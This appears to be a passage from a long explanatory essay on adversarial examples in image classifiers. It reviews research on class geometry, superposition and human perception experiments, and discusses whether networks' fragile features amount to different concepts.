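Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ falls as the perturbation budget grows. At $\lambda=20$, for example, the assumed variance of the broad measurement rises by a tenth and that of the fine one 25-fold. The table shows the effect on the two classifiers.

| Classifier | Weight on broad measurement | Weight on fine measurement | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack, budget 0.2 | Angle between gradient and the line joining the class centres |
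|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 40 | 98.7% | 9% | 83° |
| Robust | 0.91 | 1.6 | 88% | 78% | 55° |

The last column is relevant to the gradient images of robust networks. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in the worst case over possible class centres, the robust classifier's gradient lies closer than the standard classifier's to the direction from one class to the other, so following it makes an input look more like a typical member of the other class. Yet both classifiers use the same two measurements and the same class centres. They differ in how much weight they give the fine measurement, so changing the weighting alone can produce a more sensible-looking gradient.

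### An almost perfect classifier with the wrong boundary

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem without any weak cues. Points at distance 1 from the origin belong to one class and points at distance 1.3 to the other. In two dimensions the classes would be two circles with the same centre, but the researchers used 500 dimensions, where they are spheres. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones.

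An attack still found errors by moving each point along its own sphere. The true class could not change, which avoids the objection to the weak-cue model. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error the attack found was on average 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

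A simpler network shows how this can happen. After a rotation of the coordinates, its boundary is the set of points where

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1$$

The network classifies every point correctly only if all the $\alpha_i$ lie between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, it again made no errors on 20 million new ones, even though well over half of its 500 coefficients were outside that range (the paper's text gives 325 and a caption 394). It had learned an ellipsoid that cuts through the two classes in most directions, rather than a sphere that separates them.

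The network classifies random points correctly despite the mistake because their length is spread over all 500 coordinates, which brings the sum close to the average coefficient times the squared radius. If the coefficients average 0.8, the sum is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, so both classes fall on the correct side of 1. But an attacker can move a point on the inner sphere towards a single axis. If the coefficient for that axis is 1.2, the sum approaches 1.2 and the network puts the point in the outer class.

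With 50 million training points, the same network got every coefficient right. Its errors with less data therefore came from having too few examples and do not reflect any pattern that predicts the class. They are bugs in the terms of the earlier debate, so they cannot explain why networks learn the true classes from relabelled perturbations. They show that a category can have the wrong shape almost everywhere and no test on random examples may reveal it. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that in 2,000 dimensions a model could ignore 62% of its input and still err only about once in $10^{14}$ cases.

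They also proved that no network could do much better on this problem without making fewer errors overall. If a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions, that distance is about 0.10. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever way one draws the equator, so even errors packed around one pole have to reach close to most points.

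The geometric explanation is incomplete for photographs and scanned digits, which do not fill their space so evenly. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network that misclassified 0.7% of digits had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Digit classifiers are therefore more fragile than geometry alone requires.

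### The images a network confidently assigns to a class

Nobody can write down the true boundary of "cat" as one can for a sphere, but researchers can sample the images that a network puts in the class. Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli did so in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, published in March 2026. For a class $c$ they consider the set

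$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values and $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to the class. To draw a sample, they start from an image of pure random noise, repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the probability of the class, and clip any pixel value that leaves the allowed range. They stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9.

They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy, using two measures. The participation ratio compares the variances $\lambda_j$ along the samples' separate directions of variation:

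$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. The other measure uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the chance that the second is more than twice as far as the first is $2^{-d}$. That is a half on a line and about one in a million in 20 dimensions. For large $d$, this method gives only a lower bound unless there is a vast number of samples.

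| Network and images | Pixel values | Participation ratio of the network's class | Participation ratio of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

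The neighbour method gave at least 500 dimensions for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for the photographs. Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues concluded that networks confidently assign to a class exponentially many images that people would not put there. The samples from standard networks look like noise. On this account, adversarial examples exist because each class spreads so widely through image space that every picture is close to every class.

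A simplified model supports the link between dimension and distance. It treats a class as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre and gives the expected squared distance from a random image as approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R_{\text{eff}}\Big\}^2$$

where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is a kind of average radius. The left-hand term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, it is about 509 when $d=20$ and only 2 when $d=3{,}060$. Salvatore and colleagues put the total at about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and 50 for full-dimensional ones. But an attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image a squared distance of only 3. The model gives the direction of the effect, then, without showing that the classes come close enough for changes people cannot see.

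In tests on 18 networks with different levels of robustness, the more robust networks had lower-dimensional classes that were farther from random noise, which is the direction the model predicted. Squared distances ranged from near zero to about 600. Starting from photographs of other classes instead of noise gave similar, slightly shorter distances. In one of the most robust networks, which was 71% accurate under attack, some samples looked like horses, dogs and deer. Those classes had participation ratios between 80 and 140.

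None of the networks was trained specifically to have low-dimensional classes, so this is a correlation. It also has exceptions, such as a network that was 43% accurate under attack although its "frog" class had a participation ratio of 3,016. Robust networks typically give correctly classified photographs a probability of only 60% to 70%, so the 0.9 threshold excludes many photographs of frogs from their "frog" class.

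That problem is worse for CLIP, a model trained to match images with written descriptions. CLIP has no fixed classes, so in place of a class Salvatore and colleagues used the set of all images whose similarity to a description was at least 0.6. Real photographs score only about 0.3 against descriptions such as "an image of a cat", and noise scores about 0.25. The set for "a photo of a cat" therefore leaves out typical photographs of cats.

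The control description was "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Its set had as many dimensions as the sets for meaningful descriptions, and its samples also looked like noise. This shows how easily an optimiser can steer CLIP's image encoder to almost any target. The measurement is weak evidence about CLIP's concept of a bedroom, because it gives the same result when there is no concept to measure.

### Photographs as a stand-in for the human class

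The comparison with people depends on which images count as part of the human class. Salvatore and colleagues include only natural images that people would confidently assign to the class, and they report no tests with people. For the network, they include any arrangement of pixels that it assigns to the class. A human class defined the same way would also include cartoon cats, cats in false colours and grainy photographs of cats.

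That class would also have 3,072 dimensions in the strict mathematical sense, because a person who sees a cat in an image would still see one after a small enough change in any direction. The network's class has full dimension for the same reason. Its probabilities change smoothly, so an image at 92% stays above 90% after a tiny change. This is true of both fragile and robust networks. But if we kept only the photographs that a standard network confidently calls cats, their dimension would be close to that of cat photographs in general, because the network gets most of them right.

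This objection only partly applies to the participation ratio, which gives little weight to directions with little variation. Suppose photographs have a participation ratio of 10 and their pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding random grain with a standard deviation of 0.05 raises the ratio only to about 11, and grain with a standard deviation of 0.25 raises it to about 40. Tolerance of small changes therefore cannot account for the gap between people and a standard network, which has a ratio of 3,060. It matters more for the most robust networks, whose ratio of 250 may not be so far from the ratio for everything people would recognise.

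The starting point also affects the result. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so if a small change is enough to make a network confident, the samples still vary in nearly all of them. The figure of 3,060 therefore mainly reflects how close the class is to noise. It does not measure the volume of the class, since even a tiny ball in that space has 3,072 dimensions. The ten classes cannot each fill the space either, because no image can have a probability above 0.9 for two of them.

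A standard network classifies some pictures that look like noise as "cat" with over 90% confidence, which people would not do. This evidence doesn't depend on an estimate of dimension. The difference in concepts is large if a concept covers every possible input, but it matters less if a concept only has to sort things people might encounter.

Salvatore and colleagues also argue that non-robust features cannot be the sole cause of adversarial examples, because robust networks shrink the whole class rather than just ignoring particular features. But the two accounts may describe the same images. If raising the "cat" probability of a noise image adds faint patterns that predict cats in real photographs, the image would also have to change more before a network that had stopped using those patterns became confident. The size of the class does not by itself explain why a new network could learn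 anything from such patterns.

### Superposition as a rival cause

Superposition could make even familiar features fragile. A layer with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles, so if a network represents more features than that, some must overlap. If the layer represents feature $i$ by the direction $v_i$ with strength $a_i$, then reading off feature $j$ gives

$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,\langle v_i,v_j\rangle$$

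The sum is interference from other features, and it is usually small because most features are absent from any one image. Suppose that 100 features each overlap with "deer" by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for "deer" by $100\times0.1\times0.1=1$, perhaps as much as a real deer would. The perturbation would look like noise because it combines slight changes to 100 unrelated things, each of which might be as ordinary as an ear or a wheel.

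Elhage and colleagues found that adversarial vulnerability rises with superposition in small artificial networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether one causes the other. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and are trained to reconstruct them. Rare features seldom occur together, so making the features rarer leads a network to represent more of them. Across 30 networks, vulnerability increased with superposition, except for a dip where pairs of features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

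In the reverse experiment, adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In one comparison, the standard network had about twice as much average interference as the robust one. Robust networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

Gorton and Lewis had no direct measure of superposition for ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. Rebuilding should be harder when the layer has more features in superposition. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of robust networks more accurately. Adversarial images also activated more features than ordinary ones, with an average of 351 compared with 126 in the last stage under a many-step attack.

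The researchers could not manipulate superposition in ResNet18, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network more robust. They could think of no explanation besides superposition for why autoencoders do better on robust networks, but Ilyas and colleagues' account provides one. If adversarial training stops a network from using many fragile features, the autoencoder has fewer features to reconstruct.

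Casper had raised a similar objection to the original toy experiments in the essay that judged adversarial examples to be mostly features. He suggested that networks that learn more features may be easier to attack because they give an attacker more to exploit. He also criticised the measure of features per dimension, which adds up the squared weights. In many networks, doubling all the weights in a layer quadruples the measure without changing any classification. A reader replied that the toy model's weights cannot be rescaled this way, because the model uses the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, and that a finer measure unaffected by scale gave broadly similar results. Casper accepted the clarification. Gorton and Lewis used the same kind of toy model, so the reply applies to their measure too, but Casper's point about the number of features still stands.

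One way to meet it is to keep the features fixed and reduce the space for them. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, did this with a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the classifier's output. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one known class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. They could therefore check that an attack had left the correct class unchanged. For a linear network with input weights $W_e$ and output directions $w_j$ and $w_k$, the most efficient way to turn class $j$ into class $k$ is

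$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

The attacks that gradient descent found matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Attacks on image classifiers with added bottlenecks also had the predicted structure. Stevinson and colleagues concluded that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not necessary for it.

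Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not consistently reduce superposition, although it should if superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to represent its features without interference. On two-class tasks, adversarial training increased this number, up to twofold. On ten-class tasks, it often reduced the number, by as much as 60%, although wide networks could still show an increase. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost features while later ones gained many. Gorton and Lewis had used ImageNet and a different measure, which may explain why their ResNet-18 results all went in the same direction. The increases show that a network can become more robust while representing more features with the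 same number of neurons.

Superposition could also explain transfer. In the artificial task, Stevinson and colleagues found that the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the networks came to arrange their features in the same way. Correlations in the data shaped that arrangement, but the data contained no hidden pattern for the attacks to copy. The relabelling experiment is harder to explain by superposition, because new networks learned from the perturbations how to classify unaltered photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations combine traces of features that really are useful, but did not test this idea.

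## Experiments that test whether people respond to the same patterns

Premise 1 is partly a claim about human perception, but almost none of the evidence so far comes from tests on people.

The studies that tested people can seem to contradict one another because they measured different things: whether people can guess which label a network gave to an odd image, whether a perturbation slightly shifts people's choices in the direction it pushes a network, or whether people recognise things by the same pattern the network uses.

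Correct guesses count against premise 1 only if the images contain the kind of pattern found in ordinary adversarial examples. A slight bias in people's guesses would show that human vision detects some of the pattern, so "do not perceive" would be too strong if taken literally, even if people never notice the pattern or rely on it. If people could recognize images by the pattern, the premise would be false for that pattern.

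### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers. In most of their eight online experiments, people had to guess the machine's answer. One experiment had 400 participants and the others had 200 each. None had a time limit.

Five of the experiments used "fooling images", synthetic patterns that a network confidently classifies as familiar objects. For example, the network classified a round golden blob as a bagel. The other three used altered pictures of real things. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people did better than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the network on average.

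| Images | Task | Chance | Average agreement | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patterns | Choose between the network's label and a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| Synthetic patterns | Choose between the network's first and second choices | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Synthetic patterns | Guess the network's label from 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Synthetic patterns | Say what the image is, using the same 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
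| Coloured static | Match a label to one of eight images | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Guess which other digit the network saw | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | Choose between the network's label and a random one | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| 3D objects with an altered texture | Choose between the network's label and a random one | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

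The last column shows nearly universal agreement by a low standard. In the tasks with 48 labels, anyone who matched the network on two of the 48 images counted as above chance, as did half of those who matched it on one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would have met this standard. None of the 335 people in those two tasks agreed with the network on half of the images or more. On average, the network's label was only their ninth or tenth most common answer.

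People still did about five times better than chance in those tasks. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes. They tested this on 200 people, using ten of the synthetic patterns with four possible labels each, so chance was 25%. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also fitted the visible pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano could equally suggest a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. The network was more than 99% confident in its answer with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available.

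Zhou and Firestone had tried to rule out this kind of guessing by offering the label the network ranked second, such as "pretzel" for the bagel. But when a network assigns 99% probability to one label, the probabilities of the others differ very little, so the second-ranked label may not be the alternative people are most likely to pick.

The choice of images mattered as much as the choice of labels. For ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues compared the fooling image that people found most like the category with the one they found least like it. People agreed with the network's labels well above chance for the most similar images and below chance for the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both. People did no better than chance on any of the static images that the researchers generated themselves.

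Zhou and Firestone conjectured that if an adversarial image is visibly altered and fools many accurate networks, people will tend to think it resembles the class the networks assign. Dujmović and colleagues ran a related test with 20 synthetic images to which ten networks mostly gave the same labels. People picked the networks' label more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives also fitted the image. The conjecture therefore seems right only in a weak sense, because these images share broad features with the target class but not enough for people to tell that class from similar ones.

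None of this is strong evidence against premise 1, because the patterns were plainly visible. The fooling images were not small changes to photographs. The digits had up to 14% of their pixels altered, and the patches on photographs sometimes looked like miniature versions of the target. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, even with only two labels to choose from.

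They suggested that people miss such perturbations because of the limits of eyesight and screens, not because of how they classify objects. Krueger's reader later made much the same objection, which is compatible with premise 1 but challenges premise 3. Dujmović and colleagues replied that limited eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because networks also make mistakes when an image's colours or an object's pose change, and people can easily see those changes. These mistakes show that networks and people differ in more than eyesight, but eyesight could still be why people miss the perturbation in the panda image.

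### Slight biases in what people choose

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations could mislead people who saw a picture only briefly. They used three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages. They perturbed each photograph so that ten networks would classify it as the other class in its pair, and gave the networks an extra layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps. People could notice changes of that size, but would generally still give the picture the same label if they had time to look.

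Each of the 38 participants saw a photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between the two classes. For comparison, the researchers turned some perturbations upside down before adding them. The flipped perturbations were just as strong but no longer aligned with the photograph, and they changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

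Most people were less accurate when the perturbation was the right way up: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. On average, their error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher, according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). That paper, by a larger team that included all seven original researchers, presented the same data again as its first experiment.

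A perturbation might cause errors just by degrading the image, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed people photographs for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" in the cat-and-dog task. People chose the perturbation's target class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, but this effect was reliable only when they answered quickly.

When 50 other people judged the cats and dogs without a time limit, they misclassified 13.5% of the perturbed photographs and 8.9% of the comparison ones. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledged that the perturbations might therefore have caused some of the original effect by hiding important parts of the animal.

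Their new experiments avoided both the time limit and the large perturbations. About 390 people took part in each of three online experiments, with changes of 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps. In the most convincing one, people saw two versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked. For example, one version of a picture of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Their choices for the same pair of images depended on the question, so general damage to the picture cannot explain the result.

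Averaged over the four sizes, people's choices matched the perturbation about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. With changes of only 2 steps, they matched it on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the perturbations. If people and the network either detected the pattern and followed it or guessed at random, people detected it on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%. People might instead have had a very faint impression of the pattern on every trial, but either way it influenced them far less than it influenced the network.

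The effect was also a bias, not a change in what people recognised. In a separate test, people made relatively few errors when classifying single images, even with changes of 16 steps.

Whether this bias undercuts premise 1 depends on its cause. Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. If those regularities are non-robust features, people perceive them a little. But people could instead be responding to robust features that the perturbations slightly strengthen. Goh found this kind of leak in the relabelling experiment.

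The way the researchers made the perturbations makes this more likely. Each perturbation had to fool six networks at once, even when the picture was rotated by up to 30 degrees, shrunk to half its size or moved off-centre. Those requirements favour patterns with some larger structure. Elsayed and colleagues had noticed that, in one photograph of a cat, perturbations towards "dog" looked less dog-like to them when made with fewer networks. In a further experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, people preferred perturbations from networks whose perturbations contained more edges, and people use edges all the time. Separating the two explanations would require perturbations that leave robust features unchanged.

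The bias therefore weakens premise 1 only if the premise means that people are completely insensitive to these patterns. The results fit well with the claim that networks rely on these patterns far more than people do.

### Perturbations made with robust networks

Robust networks can produce perturbations with much larger effects on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo showed 119 people perturbed photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to classify each one as one of nine kinds of animal. They made the perturbations with a standard ResNet-50 and with versions trained to resist changes of up to 1, 3 or 10 in the $\ell_2$ norm.

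The perturbations tested on people went up to size 30 in the same norm, while studies of attacks on networks usually stay at or below 3. Typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, and random perturbations up to about 30 hardly affect human recognition. A perturbation of size 30 spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels changes each pixel value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps, so people can often see it.

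At size 30, perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 3 led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from the standard network had very little effect on people's answers and did not steer them towards the target animal. Blending in part of a real photograph of that animal, within the same size limit, did not steer them either. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

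Gaziv and colleagues described these perturbations as "wormholes" from one human category to another, and concluded that human perception is less stable than researchers had assumed. That holds when changes are measured by straight-line distance between pixel values. But changing a picture along a robust network's gradients tends to add recognisable parts of the target class, so a person who reports a bird may be correctly describing the altered picture.

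These people do seem to use the patterns to recognise things, but this does not refute premise 1. The patterns came from a robust network, whose training discourages the use of non-robust features. The result therefore shows that people and robust networks share some features, but not that people see the non-robust features that standard networks use. The results for the standard network support premise 1, because its perturbations hardly affected people even at ten times the size usual in attack studies.

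Differences in method could explain why Gaziv and colleagues found no targeted effect from the standard network while Veerabadran and colleagues found a bias, even though the latter's largest perturbations, at 16 brightness steps, were not much smaller. Gaziv and colleagues used a single standard network and let people choose the original animal. Veerabadran and colleagues used several networks and asked people to compare two versions of one picture, which is a much more sensitive test. A bias of a few percentage points could easily go unnoticed in the task Gaziv and colleagues used.

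Later studies used image generators to keep the pictures recognisable, so they no longer tested small perturbations. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated handwritten digits that lay on a network's boundary between two classes, or that two networks classified differently. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. For nearly 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two digits the researchers had aimed at. But for one network design, the correlation between the network's uncertainty about an image and how much people disagreed about it was only 0.08. The correlation rose to 0.74 after the researchers trained the network on people's answers, so it could evidently learn which digits people find ambiguous, although ordinary training had not taught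 it this.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested how far the resemblance between people and robust networks goes. They generated 1,008 pictures using pairs drawn from four robust ImageNet networks. The two networks in a pair confidently assigned each picture to different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit, with ten people judging each picture.

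People largely agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other nine viewers predicted a person's choice about 85% to 87% of the time. Each network matched people on 49% to 51% of choices for the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. People had to pick one of the two networks' labels, which always differed, so every answer matched exactly one network and the four scores had to average about 50%. One network could still have matched people much better than the others, but none did.

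A comparison with 17 other robust networks avoids this problem, since Reznik and colleagues had not used them to make the pictures. On average, these networks agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. Networks that were more accurate under attack did not agree with people more often. Reznik and colleagues note that adversarial training controls a network's answers only near its training photographs, and most of these pictures were probably far from those.

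## Whether a predictive pattern amounts to a concept

Standard networks rely on fragile patterns far more than people do. According to premise 3, a network that relies on them has a different concept of the class. Whether that follows depends on what these patterns are and what it takes to have a concept.

### Real patterns, noise and artefacts

Researchers at first tended to think of fragile patterns as noise that a network had wrongly treated as information. Ilyas and colleagues then argued that many are real patterns in the data. Buckner pointed out a third possibility, that they could be artefacts, which are systematic, repeatable patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, depends on both the position of the sun and the lens.

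Another of Buckner's examples is the Doppler effect. Suppose that a train's horn sounds at 400 hertz and the train is moving at 40 metres per second. Someone beside the track hears about 453 hertz as the train approaches and 358 hertz once it has passed, and may conclude that the horn changed pitch. It didn't, but the apparent change is still informative. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two pitches and $c$ is the speed of sound, 343 metres per second, the train's speed is

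$$v=c\,\frac{f_1-f_2}{f_1+f_2}$$

which gives about 40 metres per second. The pattern misleads a listener who takes it for a property of the horn and helps one who knows where it comes from.

The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to what might happen in a network, because it comes from processing a signal. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that jumps back and forth between $-1$ and $1$, the approximation with $N$ waves is

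$$S_N(x)=\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}$$

Just after an upward jump, the sum rises to about 1.18 before settling near 1. Using 125 waves instead of 5 brings this peak 25 times closer to the jump but barely lowers it. The peak therefore shows where the signal jumps but gives the wrong value for the signal there. Buckner suggests that the peak could help someone pick out the phases of a heartbeat in an electrocardiogram, but that using its height to calibrate a pacemaker could lead to serious mistakes.

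Artefacts can predict well, so accuracy on new photographs does not rule them out. The relabelling experiment shows that not all fragile patterns are noise, but it cannot show whether the predictive ones are artefacts.

Buckner proposed applying many different learning methods to the same data, because a pattern they all find is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. The results so far are mixed. Adversarial examples often transfer between supervised networks of different designs, but Li and colleagues found that fragile patterns were much less useful to networks trained without labels. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the methods have a lot in common, because similar methods can share an artefact, just as many different cameras can produce lens flares.

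In a longer, earlier version of the paper, Buckner suggested intervention as another test. Cycling through a certain forest in Germany reliably gave Buckner a migraine aura, a jagged pattern in the field of vision, probably because sunlight flickered through the trees. The aura perfectly predicted being in that forest, but removing it with medicine would not have changed the forest. Buckner allows that this test may be too strict for some sciences.

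Even a firm answer would not settle premise 3. A lens flare is an artefact whether a photographer uses it to work out the sun's position or someone counts it as a second sun, but only the photographer has the ordinary concept of the sun.

### Grue and natural kinds

Calling a concept alien suggests that some ways of grouping things are natural and others are not. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to justify that distinction. He defined something as "grue" if it is green before some future time $t$ or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been green and, since $t$ has not arrived, also grue. The same evidence therefore seems to support two conflicting predictions, that emeralds will be green after $t$ and that they will be blue.

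We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before $t$ or green after it) could define green as "grue before $t$ and bleen afterwards", and object to "green" for the same reason. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices, which might be a historical accident. W. V. Quine replied that it is not an accident, because evolution shaped our senses to notice groupings that helped our ancestors survive. This gives us some reason to trust those groupings.

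Ordinary photographs are a little like emeralds before $t$, because a person and a network agree about nearly all of them and their disagreement appears only when someone perturbs the images. Buckner directly compares grue to one kind of non-robust feature, Goh's mixtures of an informative direction with a fragile, irrelevant one. Something more reliable can always replace such a mixture. Other fragile patterns are less like grue. In the relabelling experiment, the network used such patterns to correctly classify ordinary photographs it had never seen, whereas "emeralds are grue" presumably makes false predictions about ordinary emeralds after $t$.

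Buckner therefore argues that unnatural features might still be useful to science. Quine's answer gives us a reason to trust the groupings we notice, but no reason to think other groupings would fail, and Quine himself expected mature sciences to outgrow our innate sense of similarity. Buckner's example is protein folding. In 2018 AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, entered the field's main competition for the first time and beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Later work suggested that networks may predict these shapes by detecting "interaction fingerprints" spread across the whole protein, which Buckner compares to non-robust features. Buckner calls the comparison speculative, and a pattern can be complex and hard to understand without being fragile like non-robust features.

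Scientists who relied on such patterns might predict and control more while feeling that they understood less. Buckner thinks an explanation's other merits, such as precision and accuracy, could sometimes make up for this lost sense of understanding.

*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) also gives natural kinds a smaller role. It needs them only for properties that scientists can measure directly, and judges theories by how concisely they can be stated in terms of those properties. Building a new measuring device is harder than making up a word like "grue". By this standard, a pattern of pixel values would be suspect if it took far longer to describe than other features that predict equally well. It would not be suspect just because people cannot see it, since cameras measure pixels.

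### Different senses or different categories

Krueger's reader suggested that networks may fail because of differences in their sensory processing rather than in their categories. Krueger knew of no research on this question. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, had similarly asked how to tell whether strange machine failures reflect deep differences in capacity or only superficial ones. Competence is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance is what it does in particular circumstances. For example, someone who misreads a sign in dim light performs badly but still has the competence to read.

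Elsayed and colleagues had earlier added a layer imitating the eye's blurring to networks and could still fool them with changes large enough for people to notice. This bears on the objection because limited eyesight cannot explain why people disregard a change they can see. But blurring is only a small part of human vision, so the result does not rule out other sensory differences.

The objection also assumes that we can tell where sensing ends and categorising begins. We can with a colour-blind person, because taste provides another way to check whether a strawberry is ripe. An image classifier is one long calculation from pixels to a label, and training adjusts all of it together. If early layers detect a fragile pattern and later layers count it as evidence for "gibbon", an engineer could reasonably blame either set of layers.

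### Cues and concepts

Two people might sort the same 200 birds, one by song with eyes closed and the other by shape while wearing earplugs, and agree on the name of every bird. If someone then hid a loudspeaker playing a blackbird's song next to a silent thrush, the listener would say "blackbird" and the watcher would say "thrush". They would still have the same concepts, because the listener would admit the mistake after looking. Each of them uses a cue as evidence of the kind of bird, and would set it aside for better evidence.

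Now suppose the listener sees both the thrush and the loudspeaker but insists a blackbird is present, because the listener counts anything that makes that sound as a blackbird. The two people agreed about all 200 birds, but the listener's category is different because it includes loudspeakers.

A classifier may be more like this stubborn listener. It calculates the probability of "blackbird" from its cues and may have no other information about what a blackbird is. If a learned class is a set of images, as *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes it, different cues can put different images in the set. The network's category would then differ from ours, even if both contained the same ordinary photographs.

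Not every unfamiliar concept inside a network makes its category different, however. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes four kinds of feature that could help a network tell sweaters from shoes:

- features that define the class, such as shape
- likely cues that people use, such as shoelaces
- likely cues that people do not use, such as a texture typical of sweaters
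- accidents of the dataset, such as the background

Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that the useful concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do. But the non-human concept in this example is of a texture, and a network could have it and still sort sweaters exactly as we do. Premise 3 requires the network's concept of a sweater to differ from ours.

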